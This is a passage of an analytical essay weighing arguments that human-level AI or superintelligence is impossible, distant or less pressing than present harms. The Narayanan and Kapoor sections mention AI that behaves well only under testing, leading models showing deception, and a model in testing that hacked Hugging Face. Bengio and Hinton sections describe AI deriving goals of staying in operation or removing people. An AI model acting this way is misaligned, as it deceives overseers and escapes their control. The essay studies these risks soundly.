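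The premise that engineers must emulate the brain seems weaker still. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, argues that the book establishes only a practical impossibility with current mathematics, and that human-level AI may not need a perfect model of the brain. Engineers want the performance, which many mechanisms can produce. They built language models without modeling a programmer's brain. Landgrebe and Smith describe these as partial models that handle mostly correct syntax, but call them very effective at software engineering when people carefully review the output.

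They argue that partial models of the brain won't be enough. Drugs and psychiatric illness can impair a person badly by disturbing a small part of the brain's functioning, so intelligent behavior seems to need the whole system. But this is evidence about how brains depend on their parts, and a machine with a different design might not need an equivalent of every part.

### Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem

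Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, give the most precise argument of the lot. These researchers accept that cognition is a form of computation, so they accept that a program with human-like behavior could exist. Their claim is that nobody can find one by machine learning in any realistic amount of time:

1. To build human-level AI by machine learning, an engineer must solve a certain learning problem.
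2. That problem is intractable.
3. So nobody can build human-level AI this way in practice.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and any learning method that anyone has invented or ever will. The ingredients of her problem are:

- A situation *s*, which is a string of up to *n* zeros and ones that encodes everything relevant.
- A set *B* of possible behaviors, also coded as strings. For each situation, a smaller set *B<sub>s</sub>* contains the behaviors a person might display.
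- A distribution *D* of situation-behavior pairs, from which she can draw samples without errors.
- A limit *K* on the length of the program she can store.

Her task is to find a program no longer than *K* for an algorithm *A* whose success rate *p* beats the chance rate *c* by a margin:

$$p \ge c + \epsilon(n)$$

*p* is the probability that *A* picks one of the human-like behaviors in *B<sub>s</sub>* for a random situation from *D*. The chance rate *c* is the score from choosing behaviors at random, which is the size of *B<sub>s</sub>* divided by the size of *B*. If 4 of 16 possible behaviors are human-like, random choice scores 25%, and *A* has to beat that by a margin *ε(n)*. Dr. Ingenia only has to succeed with some probability *δ(n)*. Both *ε(n)* and *δ(n)* can shrink as situations get longer, as long as they eventually stay above 1/*n<sup>d</sup>* for some fixed *d*. Van Rooij and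 colleagues set this bar very low on purpose, so that failure would count for more.

According to their theorem, this problem, which they call AI-by-Learning, is intractable. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length *n*, such as *n*³. The number of possible situations grows much faster, because every extra binary digit doubles it.

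| Length *n* | *n*³ | Possible situations, 2<sup>*n*</sup> | Time to check them all at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,024 | a millionth of a second |
| 50 | 125,000 | 1.1 quadrillion | 13 days |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 40 trillion years |

A hundred binary digits, about twelve letters of ordinary text, have a huge number of possible values, but that alone doesn't make a problem intractable. A deck of cards has about 8 × 10<sup>67</sup> possible orders, yet a child can sort one in a few minutes because sorting has a shortcut. To prove a problem intractable, a mathematician has to rule out every shortcut, usually by showing that the problem is "NP-hard," meaning at least as hard as every problem in a large class that computer scientists assume has no general fast method.

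Van Rooij and colleagues do this using another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of samples of *n*-digit strings, each labeled 0 or 1, with a promise that one of two things is true. Either an efficient program of length at most *k* predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length beats a coin toss by more than 1/2<sup>*n*<sup>1−δ</sup></sup>, where *δ* is now a constant between 0 and 1. That margin quickly becomes negligible as *n* grows. The task is to say which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable.

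The proof then goes by contradiction:

1. Suppose a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle. Treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviors, and set *K* equal to *k*.
3. Run the learning method on the samples, and test the resulting program on fresh ones.
4. Repeat this many times, though still a manageable number, and keep the best program.
5. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

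If a perfect program exists, the learning method will very probably find a program that beats chance in one of its runs, which it can't do if no such program exists. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance, and Hirahara ruled out any fast method for that problem.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that looks human in casual use but fails rigorous tests. In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest expect the sun to die before machine learning produces human-level AI.

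#### Guerzhoy's reply

The steps of the proof look fine, but the meaning of *D* changes. In the description of Dr. Ingenia's problem, *D* is the distribution of things people do, while in the proof the learning method has to work on whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle supplies, which can be any distribution a computer can sample quickly. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that these are different problems. A method might learn human behavior very well and fail on arbitrary puzzles, in which case step 2 does not hold and there is no contradiction.

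Human behavior has a great deal of structure. Chess players mostly make legal moves, and photographs contain edges and surfaces that persist from one patch to the next. A distribution would lack this kind of structure if its "behavior" were the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so that nobody can work backward from the result. A computer can quickly produce input-output pairs that no known method can learn, but people's answers to ordinary questions are not scrambled in this way.

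Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out tasks that machines can already learn. Every step applies unchanged if "human-like behavior" is replaced with "the correct label for a photograph in ImageNet," an image collection. Yet in 2012 researchers trained a neural network that classified ImageNet photographs well. By the same reasoning, it would be intractable even to learn whether a picture is darker or lighter than medium gray.

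Van Rooij and colleagues could reply, among other things, that *D* isn't completely arbitrary, since a computer must be able to sample it quickly. Guerzhoy finds this reply implied in the paper and in comments by van Rooij. The restriction is real, but the hash function satisfies it, so it doesn't narrow the choice of *D* nearly enough.

A better answer would be that people can follow any algorithm, so human behavior includes some unlearnable patterns. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do that in their heads, because their working memory is small. They can do more with pen and paper, but the written steps may then become part of the data and make learning easier. Some failures also wouldn't matter, since neither a machine nor another person could predict messages that someone encrypts with a secret random key.

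Some problems are hard in general but easy in the cases people meet, and the theorem does not show whether human behavior is one of them. This undercuts a third possible reply, that the theorem is a worst-case result and worst cases are what count. Van Rooij and colleagues also cannot fall back on their claim that Dr. Ingenia's perfect conditions make the result a lower bound on the real difficulty. Her clean data make the problem easier, but a requirement to handle arbitrary distributions may make it much harder.

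Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), which sorts skeptical arguments by the kind of computational limit they invoke, also treats the proof as flawed. Van Rooij and Guest restate the theorem without addressing the objection. But Guerzhoy acknowledges that he hasn't shown that learning human behavior is tractable. He thinks a repaired proof would need to describe human behavior in exact mathematical terms and account for the built-in biases that make some learning systems good at some kinds of data.

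### Chollet and Kelly on general intelligence

Those built-in preferences are central to a different objection, which is that a *general* superintelligence makes no sense. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* that intelligence is always specialized. An octopus is good at the problem of being an octopus, and a human at the problem of being human. He doubted that a human brain placed in an octopus's body would survive for more than a few days. The same year Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which is more than most people could do. Put together, their argument looks like this:

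1. Intelligence is always a fit between a problem-solver and an environment.
2. No problem-solver does well in every possible environment.
3. A general superintelligence would have to do well in every possible environment.
4. So a general superintelligence is impossible.

Chollet supports the second premise with the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and others developed in the 1990s. According to the theorem, if every possible rule connecting inputs to outputs is equally likely, all learning methods do equally well on average on inputs they haven't seen. Suppose a machine has to learn a yes-or-no rule for the eight strings of three binary digits, and has seen the right answers for seven of them. Two rules fit those answers, one that gives "yes" for the last string and one that gives "no." If both are equally likely, any method has a 50% chance of getting the last string right, the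 same as a coin toss.

The theorem is true, but it averages over every possible world, including those where the past is no guide to the future. In those worlds, a human brain would also do no better than chance. In the actual world, objects persist, nearby things tend to be alike and the same physical laws hold everywhere, so a learner that expects such regularities can beat one that doesn't across a very wide range of tasks. As Guerzhoy notes, a good model exists for any particular computable function, and whether learning works in our universe depends on what our universe is like, so logic alone can't settle it.

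The argument fails at its third premise. Bostrom's definition covers practically every field, not every conceivable world, so a machine could meet it and still be bad at some tasks, such as burying nuts. Kelly's claim that intelligence has many dimensions doesn't make the idea of superintelligence incoherent either. If one runner is faster than another over every distance from 100 meters to a marathon, we can say who is better without a single scale of "running ability".

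Kelly's more practical argument is that a device that does everything tends to do each thing worse than a specialized one, and he expects the same of minds. That may well be true for a fixed amount of computing power. But a machine can be larger than a human brain and use more energy, and it can call on specialized programs when it needs them. How far this gets around the trade-off depends on engineering and cost.

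In 2017, Chollet argued against the idea that a machine could improve itself explosively, but he didn't conclude that human-level AI couldn't be built. In 2025 he co-founded Ndea, a company that is trying to build it.

### The reply that brains are physical

The most common answer to all such arguments is that human-level intelligence already exists in a physical object, the human brain. Landgrebe and Smith set out a strong version of this answer. It starts from the premise that the brain is a finite physical system and changes according to physical laws. Under the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which the physicist David Deutsch proposed, a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system, though simulating a quantum system would require a quantum computer. So a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does.

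Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. They add that a simulation would need the exact starting state of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles and everything around them, which nobody could measure. They also say they are strict materialists, so an argument against non-physical minds doesn't apply to them. They are right on these points, and an engineer can't use a simulation that nobody can set up.

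Evolution counts against Landgrebe and Smith's claim that builders need a mathematical model, just as it counts against Mitchell's view that they must first understand intelligence. Evolution produced brains by trial and selection, and neural networks are also trained by trial and correction. Landgrebe and Smith would need to explain why evolution could succeed this way and training can't. Brains also count against Dreyfus's argument, if he meant it to cover all machines, because people know how to act around a sleeping baby without their neurons following a list of rules.

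The existence of brains does not refute van Rooij and colleagues' theorem, because they accept that a human-like program exists and deny only that anyone can find it. Children are a harder case for them, because a child learns to behave like the people around her from a limited sample of what they do. Evolution prepared her brain for this, so her success doesn't show that the learning is easy from scratch, but it does show that the learning is feasible with the right starting point. Guerzhoy says any repaired proof must address this possibility.

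The reply only partly answers Chollet and Kelly. The human brain proves that matter can be intelligent enough to write novels and land on the moon, despite having evolved for neither, but not that anything can be much more intelligent than that. Someone could accept that engineers will one day match the brain and still agree with Kelly that going far beyond it will cost too much.

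## The view that AI is an ordinary technology whose present harms come first

The arguments so far all rest on limits to what machines can do. Another group of skeptics could accept that machines may overcome those limits and still rank superintelligence below other AI worries. Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist who discussed AI hype with Mitchell, and his coauthor Sayash Kapoor expect AI to matter about as much as electricity. They think its effects will arrive slowly enough for people to manage with ordinary laws and engineering. Other researchers make no forecast. They hold that AI is hurting people today and that talk of extinction makes it harder to help them.

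### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into stages that run at different speeds. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns a method into a product or application. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use it, and diffusion is the wider spread of adoption, often as firms, laws and habits change. They think most benefits and harms come from use, so a sudden advance in methods doesn't produce equally sudden effects.

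Electricity is the main precedent for this view. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics, because factory owners gained little from electrification alone. The gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they trained and organized workers.

Where mistakes are dangerous, caution slows adoption further. A tool for predicting sepsis from the software company Epic looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The flaw resembles Mitchell's example of the network that looked for blurry backgrounds, but Narayanan and Kapoor draw a different lesson, that hospitals, courts and regulators have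 good reason to move slowly. They looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as estimates of criminal risk, and found that most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods.

Low-stakes uses also spread more slowly than headlines suggest. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor added that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after the first release. These figures are too old to show how people use AI in late 2026, but they illustrate that people can have access to a tool without relying on it.

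Software engineering offers a more recent test, since programmers have adopted AI faster than anyone else. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan said that AI already writes most code, yet the number of employed software engineers is still growing. He splits the job into rough thirds: deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes checking it, maintaining it and taking responsibility for it. AI has reduced the time spent writing code, and the other two parts have expanded to fill it. His interviewer, Yascha Mounk, wondered whether this only reflects the current stage of the technology, since agents may learn to do the deciding and checking too, and new companies could organize themselves around AI from the start. Narayanan's evidence counts against the simple prediction that a job disappears once a machine can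 do its central task, but it is much weaker evidence about what employers will need in ten years.

Unlike Mitchell, who put human-level AI far away, Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep rising but think AI's large social effects are far off. They advise readers in their guide not to find the theory more convincing when a new model disappoints, or less convincing when one impresses. The theory therefore doesn't rely on predictions that AI will soon stall, which have a bad record. But this also means that capability tests can hardly refute it, so the fairest evidence is the measure they propose to watch, how fast people adopt new applications for consequential work.

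### Capability, power and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as people usually imagine it, an incoherent idea. They would replace "intelligence" with capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is the ability to change one's environment. Modern people are biologically similar to their distant ancestors but have vastly more power because of better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue that an AI system should be compared with a group of people who also have AI. On that basis, they predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained human teams with simple software at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

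*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply by the AI Futures Project forecasters who expect superintelligence soon, rejects the incoherence argument on the grounds that size, like intelligence, has many dimensions, yet a jumbo jet is plainly larger than a person. Kelly's version of the argument fails for much the same reason. Narayanan and Kapoor don't need the argument, because they accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely.

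Their distinction between capability and power matters more when they turn to control. For people to lose control of AI, a capable system must first gain great power and then use it against human interests. People who fear superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone can stop a sufficiently capable system from gaining power, so they focus on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor instead prioritize keeping capable systems from gaining power, using methods engineers already know: audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a limit, and the security rule of "least privilege," under which a program gets only the access its task requires.

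Narayanan and Kapoor also think that organizations extend trust in stages. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory. This is a good answer to Russell's climate controller example, because the controller would presumably have misread many smaller instructions first. But staged trust offers little protection against a system that behaves well only while people are testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they treat it as an engineering problem, since developers can inspect a model's internals and use other AI systems to help catch it. Their confidence depends on detection methods improving at least as fast as models' ability to deceive.

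Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. An asteroid with a 2% chance of hitting the Earth is speculative in this sense, because better measurements will settle whether it hits. They say nuclear war isn't speculative, because no amount of observation would settle whether it will happen. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters of nuclear war also disagree widely, and that a hidden fact, such as a leader's plans, could settle their question too. It adds that in early March 2020 some people considered a COVID pandemic too speculative to worry about. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly treat a speculative risk as a reason to fund research, as they recommend. But until someone has done that research, calling the risk speculative doesn't justify treating it as small.

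They write that if AI is a normal technology, its slower social harms are "far more important than the catastrophic ones." They list entrenched discrimination, heavy job losses in particular occupations, inequality, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and the concentration of power.

Narayanan and Kapoor favor resilience over nonproliferation in AI policy. Nonproliferation means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licenses, export controls or a ban on models that anyone can download. Resilience means preparing society to absorb harm and recover from it. They favor resilience partly because harmful and harmless requests to a model often look the same. For example, a request for a persuasive email may not show whether the sender wants to sell shoes or steal passwords. Spam filters, browser warnings and staff training work against fraudulent emails no matter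 who wrote them.

They also doubt that governments could enforce nonproliferation. Their May 2026 update for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, points out that nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, while the main techniques for building AI are public knowledge. They estimate that the best closed systems are at most a few months ahead of publicly available ones. If restrictions can delay proliferation by only months, society should use that time to prepare. Restrictions also leave AI in the hands of a few companies, so one flaw in a popular model could affect every product built on it.

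They acknowledge that if they are wrong about AI, some of their proposals, such as releasing models openly and spreading control among many regulators, might make a superintelligence harder to contain. They recommend going ahead cautiously and staying ready to change course. They refuse to put a probability on catastrophe because they see no similar past events or precise models to base one on. But their recommendation to go ahead, even cautiously, depends on that probability being fairly low.

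### The reply that AI may not wait for slow adopters

The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the wrong adopters, because the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption. Hospitals were slow to buy sepsis software, but in one study 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such surveys count trivial uses together with serious ones. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12% of doctors in 2024 reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The gap between 76% and 12% shows how much such figures depend on the question.

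The two sides also draw opposite lessons from self-driving cars. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but cars took over two decades to learn to drive because developers couldn't let them crash freely. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similarly slow progress wherever errors have serious consequences. The AI Futures Project notes that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. No law of nature prevents a machine from learning as much from as little experience, and the need to avoid errors would hardly slow a machine that could.

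Its most important objection is that AI companies face little regulation, know their products better than anyone and can use a new model the day it is ready. If AI speeds up AI research, the better models that result will speed it up further, a loop called recursive self-improvement. In 2025 the AI Futures Project expected this loop to begin within two to ten years and to produce systems that could find ways around the remaining obstacles, including red tape.

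Narayanan and Kapoor respond that the obstacles lie outside the AI system, which can't shorten a drug trial or reform air traffic control by improving its own design. In a footnote to their guide, however, they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if recursive self-improvement happens. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) defended the theory "unless and until" such a break occurs, and added that he wasn't very worried about it.

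Their guide also said that researchers were nowhere close to self-improvement, a claim that has held up less well. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, reports an outside assessment that AI was probably causing most of a recent speedup in progress at Anthropic. Faster progress at an AI laboratory does not by itself speed up the wider economy, so the external obstacles may still hold. Williams, a philosopher who broadly shares Narayanan's doubts, thinks that arguments of this kind can at most show that believers in superintelligence are wrong about the speed and scale of AI progress, not its direction.

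Slow adoption offers even less protection against a system that acts on its own online. The journalist Derek Thompson praised the normal-technology essay and agreed with it about jobs but not about danger. In their reply, Narayanan and Kapoor grant that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organizational adoption. So can an AI agent that nobody has ordered to attack. The OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face was still in testing, so no customer had to adopt it first.

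The argument that adoption takes decades doesn't apply to this kind of harm, so Narayanan and Kapoor rely on defenders keeping up with attackers. They have a decent precedent in the automated tools that have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Anybody could download these tools, and defenders gained more from them than criminals did. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim the change was painless, since for a while 15-year-olds could knock major websites offline. A larger problem for their argument is that institutions also have to adopt the defenses. A hospital that takes twenty years to adopt a useful AI tool may be just as slow to adopt protection against a hostile one, while attackers face no such delay. They concede that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that the American government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires.

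### Yann LeCun on language models and central control

Yann LeCun, the former chief AI scientist at Meta, believes that people can build human-level machines but that language models are the wrong way to do it. One of his arguments is about error. A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time, and each choice becomes part of the text it continues from. If every step carries a chance *e* of taking the answer irretrievably off course, the chance that an answer of *n* steps stays on course is

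$$(1-e)^n$$

If each step carries a 1% risk of error, a 100-step answer comes out right 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step answer almost never does. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if mistakes can't be undone. A model that rereads its draft, tests its code or runs a proof through a checking program can find and correct mistakes. AI systems now produce long computer-checked proofs, which they could hardly do if every mistake ruined the result.

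LeCun also argues that text contains too little information about the world. By his estimate, a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text. He wants machines to learn from video, to predict broadly what will happen next rather than every detail, and to plan with those predictions. Raw quantity is a questionable measure, though, because most video frames nearly repeat the one before, and people who are blind from birth develop full general intelligence. Even if LeCun is right that researchers need another method, human-level AI isn't necessarily far away, since they might find that method next year or in fifty years.

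His ranking of dangers doesn't depend on any of this. According to the Washington State broadcaster TVW, he calls "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, because AI will come to mediate everything people read and hear. If one or two companies supply the assistants everyone uses for news and advice, they can shape what a whole society believes. Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar fear, which is one reason they dislike rules that only giant companies can afford to follow. The worry about central control is compatible with the worry about superintelligence, because a monopoly on AI becomes more dangerous as the AI becomes more capable, even if the AI does exactly what its owners want.

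LeCun's impatience with takeover stories echoes a well-known remark by Andrew Ng, who in 2015, as chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared fear of killer robots to worry about overpopulation on Mars.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Ng's joke implies that worrying about superintelligence wastes time. Several researchers make the more serious charge that it hurts people. In 2016, Kate Crawford of Microsoft, quoted by Baum, called superintelligence at worst "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today." The charge became common in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. That spring, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two coauthors replied that the hypothetical dangers in the letter drew attention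 away from exploited workers, data taken without consent, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made a similar case in *Scientific American*, adding that talk of all-powerful future AI benefits companies that sell AI.

In the 2023 Noema essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues explain how fear of extinction from AI would distract from its present harms. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many problems, and funders have limited money. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a frightening topic can crowd out others. They compare extinction from AI with an asteroid strike, which society guards against with a modest budget while spending far more on clean energy.

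Richards and colleagues think society can afford to wait because the path to extinction has visible checkpoints. To do without people, an AI would need fully automated mines, shipping, power plants and chip factories, or control over weapons of mass destruction. Each would take years to build, and people could intervene at each. But the checkpoints help only if someone acts on them, and companies that profit from automation may prefer to carry on. Richards and colleagues don't want research on existential risk to stop, but they object to making the risk a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war.

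They grant in their essay that talk of rogue AI at least gets politicians and the public to think about AI safety. If so, such talk could increase concern about present harms rather than reduce it.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives make the public less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within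 ten years, and how much they would matter.

The headlines about extinction did make people take extinction more seriously. On a five-point scale, they raised AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the February 2024 experiment and by 0.25 in June. The distraction argument predicts that the same headlines would lower concern about immediate harms. Here is what happened to those ratings:

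| Rating of immediate harms | February 2024 (3,000 in the US) | May 2024 (3,000 in the US and UK) | June 2024 (4,800 in the US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them, 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years, 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur, 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the February increase is statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested, and it goes against the distraction argument. The one result that supports the argument, a fall of 0.42 in May, narrowly misses significance after the correction and disappeared in June with a larger sample. In June, participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. So the experiments give little reason to think that a few alarming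 headlines make ordinary people care less about bias or job losses.

But the people who say that talk of AI catastrophe distracts from present harms are mostly worried about institutions. A survey participant can rate two dangers nine out of ten, but a foundation can't give the same million dollars to two causes. Hoes and Gilardi measured the opinions of paid volunteers right after a single exposure. They didn't study the effects of years of news coverage or the choices of legislators and grant-makers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, also treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, and leaves open whether funding, expertise and regulatory attention are diverted.

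*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes further and calls the claim that talk of extinction distracts from immediate harms largely unsupported, because attention to those harms has held steady or grown alongside such talk. Consistent with this, Narayanan and Kapoor note that American state legislatures considered about 700 AI bills in 2024 and passed dozens. But attention to present harms might have grown faster without the talk of extinction. To find out, someone would have to trace grants, hearings and statutes, and estimate what work on present harms would otherwise have received.

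Richards and colleagues have a better argument, which is about law rather than attention. Some rules that guard against a rogue superintelligence would obstruct work on present harms. For example, if a government restricts the open release of models and training data, it may be harder for outside researchers to examine them for bias and for small companies to compete with large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the same conflict, between nonproliferation and resilience.

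Baum argued in 2016 that many other measures serve both concerns. He wanted the field to value benefit to society above technical achievement for its own sake. He also wanted more research on side effects, because keeping a military drone from killing civilians and keeping a stock-trading superintelligence from attacking people are versions of the same problem. He wanted governments to hire and consult more people who understand AI, which was difficult when private companies paid so well and much of the industry distrusted regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor's list of measures that help however AI develops includes whistleblower protection, accident reporting and early-warning systems.

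Baum concluded that nobody needs to choose between the two sets of dangers. That holds for the measures he named, but a government does have to choose whether to let companies publish their most capable models.

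## The case for ranking superintelligence high even if it is distant

The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied to Oren Etzioni in 2016, complaining mainly that he had refuted a claim nobody had made. Etzioni had treated distant dates, including Russell's own answer of "more than 25 years," as a sign that experts saw no threat. But the argument in the book he was attacking, Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, doesn't depend on superintelligence arriving soon. Dafoe and Russell quote Bostrom's statement that it is "no part of the argument in this book" that a big breakthrough is close.

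Dafoe and Russell worry about the goals people will give to machines. They expect that people will one day run an optimization process more intelligent than the humans who specified its objectives. People won't be able to predict what it does, and they may not be able to undo it. This could go badly even if the machine isn't conscious or malicious. The mathematician Norbert Wiener stated the problem clearly in 1960, and Dafoe and Russell wrote that researchers still hadn't solved it.

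Etzioni had also complained that gloomy predictions ignore AI's benefits, such as fewer medical errors. Dafoe and Russell answered that an engineer who studies how a nuclear power station might melt down isn't ignoring cheap electricity. They also cited Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the leading nuclear physicist of his day, who dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine" on September 11, 1933. Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction. The anecdote shows that an expert's confidence isn't much protection when a mistake would do great harm. One anecdote can't show that experts usually put breakthroughs too far away, and in AI the famous mistakes, such as Herbert Simon's, were mostly predictions that breakthroughs would come sooner than they did.

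Etzioni replied that claims about AI risk should rest on data. That is reasonable, but nobody has data on superintelligence, so the case for worrying about it early has to rest on argument.

### Stakes and lead time

Put together from several of its defenders, the argument goes like this:

1. People may build a superintelligence within a few decades, although nobody knows when.
2. It may pursue goals that its makers didn't intend.
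3. If it does, the harm could be enormous and irreversible.
4. Learning how to prevent this could take longer than the warning people will get.
5. People can do some of that work before they know how the machine will be designed.
6. So they should start now, even if superintelligence is probably far off.

The case for ranking superintelligence high makes only a modest claim about when it will arrive. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015) quotes the computer scientist David McAllester, who recalled that the AI pioneer John McCarthy used to say human-level AI was between five and five hundred years away. McAllester thought this much uncertainty made it prudent to think about the problem. Anyone who accepts McCarthy's range can't treat the next 25 years as safe, but a reader persuaded by Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility argument can, and doesn't need to consider the rest of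 the case.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told The Hub in 2023 that unintended goals might be dangerous because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system stays in operation and controls its surroundings. A capable planner can work out that these aims are useful, so nobody has to program them. Geoffrey Hinton made the same point in September 2026, warning that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people," even if no bad actor is involved (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). Mitchell rejects this premise because she thinks a generally intelligent machine would have absorbed human values along the way.

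Lead time matters because some preparation requires political action, which can be slow. Bengio told The Hub that governments have known about climate change for decades and done little. He didn't know when superhuman AI would come, but he thought preparation should start now "whether it's three years or 30 years."

Some well-known skeptics have accepted that superintelligence deserves some attention now, even if it is distant. Slate Star Codex quotes Yann LeCun as saying that even if an AI uprising is very unlikely and very far away, people still need to think about it and design precautions, as bioethics panels did before genetic engineering was common. Eric Horvitz, who had coauthored the 2015 list of near-term worries, thought that even a small chance of such scenarios was worth some time and effort. Slate Star Codex concluded that skeptics and those worried about superintelligence differ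 less about when human-level AI will arrive than about when to start preparing. In 2015 both sides wanted a few bright people to work on the problem and nobody to panic, but they could still disagree about where it ranks.

### A worked example with invented numbers

An example makes it easier to see what the ranking depends on. Every number here is invented.

- **Chance of arrival:** 30% within 25 years, spread evenly over years 5 to 25.
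- **Warning:** people will see superintelligence coming five years ahead. They haven't yet, so it can't arrive before year 5.
- **Lead time:** safety research takes 15 years and is useless until it is finished.
- **Harm:** if superintelligence arrives before the research is finished, there is a 10% chance that it kills all eight billion people. If it arrives afterward, it kills nobody.
- **The alternative:** the same effort could instead prevent a near-term AI harm that would kill 100,000 people a year, or 2.5 million over the 25 years.

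If the research starts today, it ends in year 15. People are then unprepared only if superintelligence arrives between years 5 and 15, which is half of the possible period, so the chance of being unprepared is 15%. If they wait for the warning, they have five years to do fifteen years of research, and that chance is the full 30%. Waiting therefore raises the chance of catastrophe from 1.5% to 3%, which means 120 million more deaths on average.

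Superintelligence ranks far above the near-term harm here, even though there is a 70% chance it won't arrive in the period. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Chance of being unprepared if work starts now | Chance if work waits for the warning | Average lives saved by starting now | Higher-ranked worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 30% | 120 million | Superintelligence |
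| Chance of arrival is 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.5% | 2 million | Near-term harm |
| Research takes 4 years | 0% | 0% | 0 | Near-term harm |
| Nobody can do useful research before the warning | 30% | 30% | 0 | Near-term harm |

So the low ranking still holds if the chance of superintelligence arriving in the period is below about 0.6%, if the research can be done quickly, or if early research is useless. Cal Newport's Tyrannosaurus paddock is an example of quick preparation.

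Distance alone is less reassuring than it seems, because even if superintelligence were guaranteed not to arrive for 25 years, people could delay the fifteen-year research program by only ten years and still finish it in time.

### Three answers from the skeptics

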